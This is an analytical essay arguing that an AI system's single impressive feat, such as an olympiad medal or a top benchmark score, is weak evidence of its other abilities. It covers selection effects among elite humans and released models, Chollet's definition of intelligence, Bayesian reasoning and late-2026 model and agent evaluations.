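*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, seems to challenge the idea that early success predicts later success. It draws on data about more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players, and reports that the best young performers and the best adults in a field are nearly 90% different people. For example, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of those who competed internationally as adults had not done so as juniors.

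These figures are compatible with a strong link between early and adult performance. The review measures the share of people elite at either age who were elite at only one. By a calculation that is not in the review, if performance at the two ages correlated at 0.6, about 90% of the people in the top 1% at either age would be there at only one. About 19% of the top juniors would become top adults, close to the 18% for athletes. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that international juniors are far more likely than other young athletes to reach the adult international level, with odds about 49 times as high.

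Their most dramatic figure is partly due to unequal group sizes. They find that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. But there are five times as many top earners as top children, so the two groups would be 80% different even if all of those children became top earners.

The more surprising claim is that the very best adult performers had done less well early on than those just below them. World-class athletes had performed worse in their youth than athletes who peaked at national level. Nobel laureates had a lower citation ranking early in their careers than nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but their ratings at age 14 had been 62 points lower. The chess comparison involves only 24 players.

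Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard, who calls the negative relationship "the mechanical consequence of selection". Güllich and colleagues had rejected one version of this objection, arguing that range restriction can't explain a negative relationship. They are right, and the same reasoning limits Nivard's objection. If researchers select people only by adult performance, and childhood and adult performance are related by a straight line, the best of them should still have been slightly better as children.

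A reversal requires a filter that also depends on early performance. Sport may well have one, because a promising junior gets funding and coaching and can stay at national level for years, while a late developer of the same adult standard may have given up long before. If early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 in the population, but the data include only athletes whose sum of the two is in the top 1%, the correlation in the data will be −0.55. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports that selection alone produced misleading trade-offs in simulations, and that longitudinal data from chess and athletics confirmed the pattern. The results depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

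The same doubt applies to the review's finding about breadth. World-class performers had practised their own discipline less than those just below them and had spent more time on other disciplines. Nobel laureates, for instance, had on average two serious pursuits outside their field. Güllich and colleagues believe this wide experience helped them, and it may have. But people who reached the top with less specialised practice must have had some other advantage, which could also have left them time for other pursuits.

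### Models that skipped the filters

A human medallist has had to work towards a goal for years, learn from a teacher's comments and keep up with other school subjects, at least to some extent. If a model reaches a medal-winning score through reinforcement learning on thousands of competition problems, the score shows that the training worked, but it is no evidence that the model can do any of these things.

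Pretraining gives a model a large vocabulary and wide factual knowledge, neither of which reaching olympiad level guarantees in a person. A model with an olympiad score will therefore probably know more history than a human medallist, but we could have predicted that without knowing its score.

The calculation about a person 4 standard deviations above average is also hard to apply to language models, because it requires a stable population. As Kearns points out, the population of language models changes much faster than a human one, so a model far above average may stay there for only a few months.

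### How developers and benchmark makers select

**Training for known benchmarks** can raise or lower correlations. If every developer trains for the same popular benchmarks, differences in budget will raise the correlations among those benchmarks but lower their correlations with tests that nobody trains for. Correlations also fall if developers train for different benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, the median in Epoch AI's data, and only some developers train specially for one of them, which increases the variance of its scores by half without making any model worse at anything. The correlation drops to 0.60.

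Decisions about which models to release usually lower the correlations between benchmark scores. A developer who releases only models with a high average score applies a joint filter, because a model can pass with brilliant mathematics and mediocre programming or the reverse. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 among all trained models, they will correlate at 0.40 among the half with the best averages and at 0.04 among the top tenth. Apparent trade-offs between the skills of leading models may therefore reflect which models developers released. If a developer also holds back lopsided models, the correlation rises again because the remaining models score similarly on both benchmarks.

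Comparing only the newest models also restricts the range and weakens correlations. Epoch AI gives the example of Fiction.liveBench, whose ranking may disagree with those of other benchmarks because its results cover only models released since December 2024. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.73 would fall to about 0.3 among models with 30% of the full spread. Mixing old and new models widens the spread, and doubling it raises a correlation of 0.5 to 0.76. Correlations can therefore be weak among this year's leading models even if there is a strong general factor across all models.

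Selective reporting makes a model look more capable across the board than it is. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 listed nineteen benchmarks on which the model was ahead of its rivals, as Epoch AI notes, but readers of such a table can't tell which other tests the developer ran. If benchmarks correlate at 0.73 and a developer tests an average model on 20 of them, its best result will typically be about one standard deviation above average. The model will look strong if the developer publishes only that result.

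Selective reporting usually weakens the correlations between benchmarks. When developers omit poor scores, the published data lack the models that did badly and so cover a narrower range. Kearns cites a study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If some companies submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result, their scores will depend more on luck than their competitors' do, which also weakens the correlation with other benchmarks.

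Benchmark makers also select for difficulty, if Epoch AI's analyst is right that tests the leading models fail attract the most attention. At first, scores on these tests tend to correlate weakly with scores on other benchmarks, because scores close to zero, like those on saturated benchmarks, differ largely by chance. The maker may also have discarded every question that one particular model could answer, which puts that model at a disadvantage regardless of its general ability. Once developers train for the new test, better-funded companies are likely to pull ahead on it as they did on the others, and the correlations should rise.

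Developers could remove much of this distortion by publishing results for the models they decided not to release, on benchmarks chosen before testing began. Researchers could then check whether a trade-off among released models also appears among all the models a company trained, though they would still have to allow for differences in size and release date.

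## What one feat says about other abilities

When an AI system reaches a medal-winning score at the olympiad, many people infer that it must be good at a great deal else. Written out, the inference is:

1. People who achieve this feat are able at much else.
2. This system achieved the feat.
3. Whatever links the feat to other abilities in people also links them in this system.
4. So this system is able at much else.

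The first premise is true of many feats, but only as a tendency, which is stronger for some feats than for others. Success in olympiad mathematics is good evidence that a person has other abilities, while success in chess is weaker evidence because chess skill correlates only weakly with reasoning and knowledge. The second premise is usually easy to check, although "this system" may include a good deal of software around the model.

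The weak point is the third premise, which people rarely state. In a person, the link between doing well at an olympiad and having other abilities may come from the general condition of the brain, years of schooling, control of attention, abilities that helped one another grow, or the way contestants are selected. In a language model, it is more likely to come from size, pretraining text and whatever the developer paid to improve. The causes in models could produce correlations as strong as those in people, but not necessarily between the same abilities. Without the third premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, though it may still be true.

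Bayes' rule shows how much the missing link matters:

odds after the feat = odds before × (chance of the feat if able elsewhere) / (chance of the feat if not)

Suppose we want to judge from an olympiad medal whether a person can run a research project. Before we know about the medal, the probability is 20%, or odds of one to four. If one in 1,000 people who can run a project could win a medal, against one in 100,000 of those who can't, a medal multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability to 96%. Now take an AI system that a developer has trained heavily on olympiad problems, and start from the same 20%. If the system would reach a medal score 90% of the time with the ability to run a project and 60% of the time without it, a medal score multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 27%. These numbers are invented, but the medal really is weaker evidence in the second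 case, because training can make a feat likely in a system that has few other abilities.

### Skill in people and skill in machines

The AI researcher François Chollet made this argument in general terms in 2019. Nobody is born good at chess, so a person who plays well has learned to do so with the limited practice a human life allows, which takes general ability. A developer can give a machine the same skill by building in knowledge or supplying almost unlimited practice. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, says this lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalises.

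Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the credit a system earns on one task is

credit = value of the skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average credit over a wide range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising is greater the more the task differs from what the system has practised. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, and both start with 10 units of prior knowledge. If one needed 10 units of experience and the other 1,990, the first earns 100 times as much credit.

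*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. This objection doesn't weaken Chollet's point about feats. Even if intelligence includes much more, a skill is poor evidence of intelligence when nobody knows how much practice it took.

His own test is harder to defend. The original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few examples of a rule applied to coloured grids and asks the test-taker to apply it to a new one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize's representative largely conceded this in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, explaining that the test measures learning within a narrow domain and is not a test of human-level general intelligence.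 Inferring other abilities from a high score is therefore still an extrapolation from one feat.

Models now get such scores on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, which consists of small games that the player has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and that its learning efficiency had improved greatly. This is close to the evidence Chollet asked for. But his formula also takes into account the knowledge and practice a system has before the test, and outsiders don't know how much OpenAI had trained the model on similar games.

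### A high rank among models is not a high level

The argument could also be made using only data from AI models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a model with an impressive result in mathematics should also rank high among models on many other tasks. These correlations don't predict how it compares with a person. In the invented table below, tasks A and B correlate at 0.9 across five models.

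| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 4% |
| Model 2 | 84% | 8% |
| Model 3 | 88% | 6% |
| Model 4 | 92% | 10% |
| Model 5 | 96% | 12% |
| Typical person | 60% | 90% |

Every model beats the typical person at A and fails badly at B. The best straight line through the five points predicts that even a model with a perfect score on A would get only about 13% on B. If every model scored 80 points higher on B, they would all be at roughly the human level, but the correlation would still be 0.9, because it depends only on how far each score is from the models' average on that test.

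The problem doesn't arise with people, because psychologists express both scores relative to the same population. Predicting that someone is 2 standard deviations above average in reasoning means predicting that they reason better than about 98% of people. But a model 2 standard deviations above the average model could be anywhere on the human scale.

The ADeLe Team, researchers who built an alternative way to profile AI systems, point out a related limit of factor analysis. If nearly all models of a generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains hardly any of the differences between them, so no factor will appear for it. A study of the five models above would find a strong general factor but would not show that all five are very bad at B.

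The team go too far, however, in calling it inconsistent to believe that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged, meaning far above the human level at some tasks and far below it at others. The five models have both a single general factor, which describes how they differ from one another, and extreme jaggedness, which describes how they all differ from people.

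### From chess programs to general-purpose models

Game-playing programs are the clearest cases in which success at one task doesn't imply other abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. Its programmers supplied the knowledge of chess, and fast hardware searched through possible moves, so it won without the abilities a person needs to play chess well.

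At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of the 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and neither system could have summarised a newspaper article. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with general-purpose language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit. The 2025 result was better evidence of wide ability, partly because earlier versions of such models could already write, program and answer questions about history. However, Google had given its model worked solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems, so its score did not reflect general ability alone.

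Most of what we could infer about the 2025 models came from knowing what kind of system they were. We also learned from the medal that such a system could now sustain a long, careful argument in mathematics, but we still had to test whether it could do so in law or biology.

### One frontier model in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and some of its results are remarkable. The figures below come from *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's survey of test results and users' reactions.

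| Test | Score | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 100% or 70.3%, depending on the software around the model | No earlier model had reached 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 95.8% | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Ember-0 (robotics) | 41% | 20% (previous best) |
| GDPx, alignment tasks | 37.6% | 9.3% (previous best) |

Percentages on different benchmarks are not comparable, because each depends on how hard the makers chose to make the questions. These scores therefore don't show that the model is superb at puzzles and poor at robotics. Its two lowest scores here are the ones furthest ahead of earlier models. To say that it is better at games than at robotics, we would need a common measure, such as how well people do on both.

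GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by almost 30 points. The higher one uses settings adapted to OpenAI's own system, and the lower one uses a standard set-up that ARC Prize applies to every developer's models. OpenAI said the changed settings better reflected real use and didn't specifically target the benchmark. Even so, the gap makes it hard to say what the system achieved without describing the set-up.

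Comparing a model with its rivals is a better guide to its strengths. GDPx has 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. That combination would be strange in a person, because several of the other fields involve a lot of programming.

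Users describe a different kind of unevenness. According to thezvi, the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, so it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". Several users said it made quick progress on difficult mathematics or logic, and one said it finished a project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. At Every, a company of about 30 people that tests new models on its own work, nobody who tried the model switched back to it. Staff there found it worse at writing than its predecessor and too quick to stop when building software, but another user thought it wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment.

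A composite score would hide these differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally in its Intelligence Index. A model that scored 80 in two of these areas and 34 in the other two would get 57, the same as a model that scored 57 in all four. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the latter run slightly below its maximum effort, both scored 62, though many users found the two models very different to work with.

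### Good engineering, poor research

AI research requires both engineering and judgement, and people usually learn them together. A student who can run hundreds of experiments has normally spent years watching supervisors decide which ones are worth running. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether engineering skill and judgement also occur together in AI agents.

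The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't have seen the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate computing budget. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from hypotheses that the authors agreed were sensible and similar to their own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the studies' design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried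 on in the same direction.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults, and another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. The study didn't test human researchers under the same conditions. The original authors had worked for months, and many researchers would also fail to answer such a question in six days. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because both agents finished hours early, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

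Before the results came in, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors. The median estimate of the chance of an acceptable paper was 30%. Even specialists who knew the set-up well couldn't reliably predict which parts of the job the agents would manage. The result is evidence that an agent can be better at engineering than at judgement, but both models have since had successors, so it doesn't show what the best agents can do now.

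### The case for extrapolating

The best evidence on the other side is how widely general-purpose models have improved. OpenAI's table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 30 measures of capability, from reading sheet music to analysing software, and Astra scores higher on every one. Developers choose which results to publish, but selection alone is unlikely to explain gains on so many varied measures.

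Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, shows the same pattern.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| RoboDojo (a simulated two-armed robot) | 27.6% | 64.9% |

The programming and robot figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The older scores for the other two benchmarks come from OpenAI's table, and the newer ones come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which warns readers to treat developers' own figures as claims.

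According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do, and it outperformed most systems built for the purpose. If so, developers do not have to train each ability separately. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim, because a model "never explicitly trained" on a task could still have trained on a lot of related material, such as simulations, computer vision problems and robotics code.

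Bayes' rule also gives more weight to a feat achieved without special training. Suppose the earlier system, with its 20% chance of being able to run a research project, had no training on olympiad problems, and would reach a medal score half the time if it could run such a project but only 5% of the time if it couldn't. A medal would then multiply the odds that it can run one by 10, raising the probability to 71%, compared with 27% for the heavily trained system.

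It is therefore reasonable to expect a general-purpose model that sets a record in one field to be better than its predecessor in many others. But the size of its gain on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its gain on another, even when both test science. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of research tasks that an agent carries out on a computer, rose by 42 points, while the score on LifeSciBench rose by 0.4.

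### Putting people and models on the same scales

A more direct approach is to measure people and models together, but no single score can rank them correctly on both abstract puzzles and science questions. Most people solve nearly all of the simpler puzzles but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

In August 2026, analysts extended the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index by giving every test-taker four skills instead of one. They included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is

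score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

where *g* is the score from guessing, each θ is the test-taker's level on one skill, each *a* is how much the benchmark relies on that skill, *d* is its difficulty, and *S* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Adding the terms lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. The analysts also tried a version in which it couldn't, as in process overlap theory, but their program failed to find a stable solution.

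The analysts interpreted the four skills as abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work on long tasks, and performance on older question-answering tests. In scientific knowledge, the best models outperformed every human group, including the committees. In abstract reasoning, they were probably above the average adult but below experts. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and people with a doctorate in the subject scored 43%, but the model isn't necessarily the better chemist, because the lead in science mostly reflects breadth of recall.

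Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and many different solutions fitted them. To get a usable answer, the analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently. GPT-6 Astra came out days later, so the positions of the best models are already out of date.

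The ADeLe Team defined 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences, rather than deriving them from the models in the sample. They also wrote a rubric for how much of each ability a question demands. A model's profile is its success rate at each level of demand. Because the levels describe the questions, a model's profile doesn't change when somebody releases a better model, and people could in principle have profiles on the same scales.

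A profile also gives testable predictions. For 15 models, the team compared each model's profile with the demands of questions from unfamiliar tasks to predict which questions it would answer correctly. They measured accuracy as the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher prediction than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The results ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, only slightly worse than for new questions from familiar tasks, and much better than extrapolating from one feat. But all 15 models predate the team's first preprint in March 2025, and the team acknowledges that the method needs updating for today's agents.

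Test names can mislead. One study of 14 benchmarks gave nine of them a validity of 0%, including one called "Reasoning", because the abilities they demanded didn't match those they were supposed to measure. Someone extrapolating from a feat to other abilities may therefore already be wrong about which abilities the feat required.

Other schemes rely more on judgement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes scales on which experts assign levels to AI systems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities and calculate, as a percentage, how close a model is to a well-educated adult. Like any average, this percentage can hide where a model falls short, but the separate scores behind it show this.

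### What to ask before extrapolating

Most of the information needed to judge a feat is cheap for a developer to provide:

- What produced the result? The answer should cover the model's version and settings, the software around it, the number of attempts, the cost, and any help from people.
- How much training did the model have on tasks of this kind? Thousands of practice problems make the feat weaker evidence of anything else.
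- Could the model have seen the questions or answers? Private questions reduce this risk, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or withheld answers.
- How do people do on the same test, with the same time and tools? Without this, the score gives only the model's rank among models.
- Which other tests did the developer run, and what were the worst results?
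- What does the other task require that the feat did not? An olympiad contestant receives a precise question that has an answer, while a researcher has to find a question worth asking and notice when an approach has failed.
- Has anyone tried this model on the other task? Even a small trial with new problems and a human comparison is usually better evidence than the most impressive result elsewhere.
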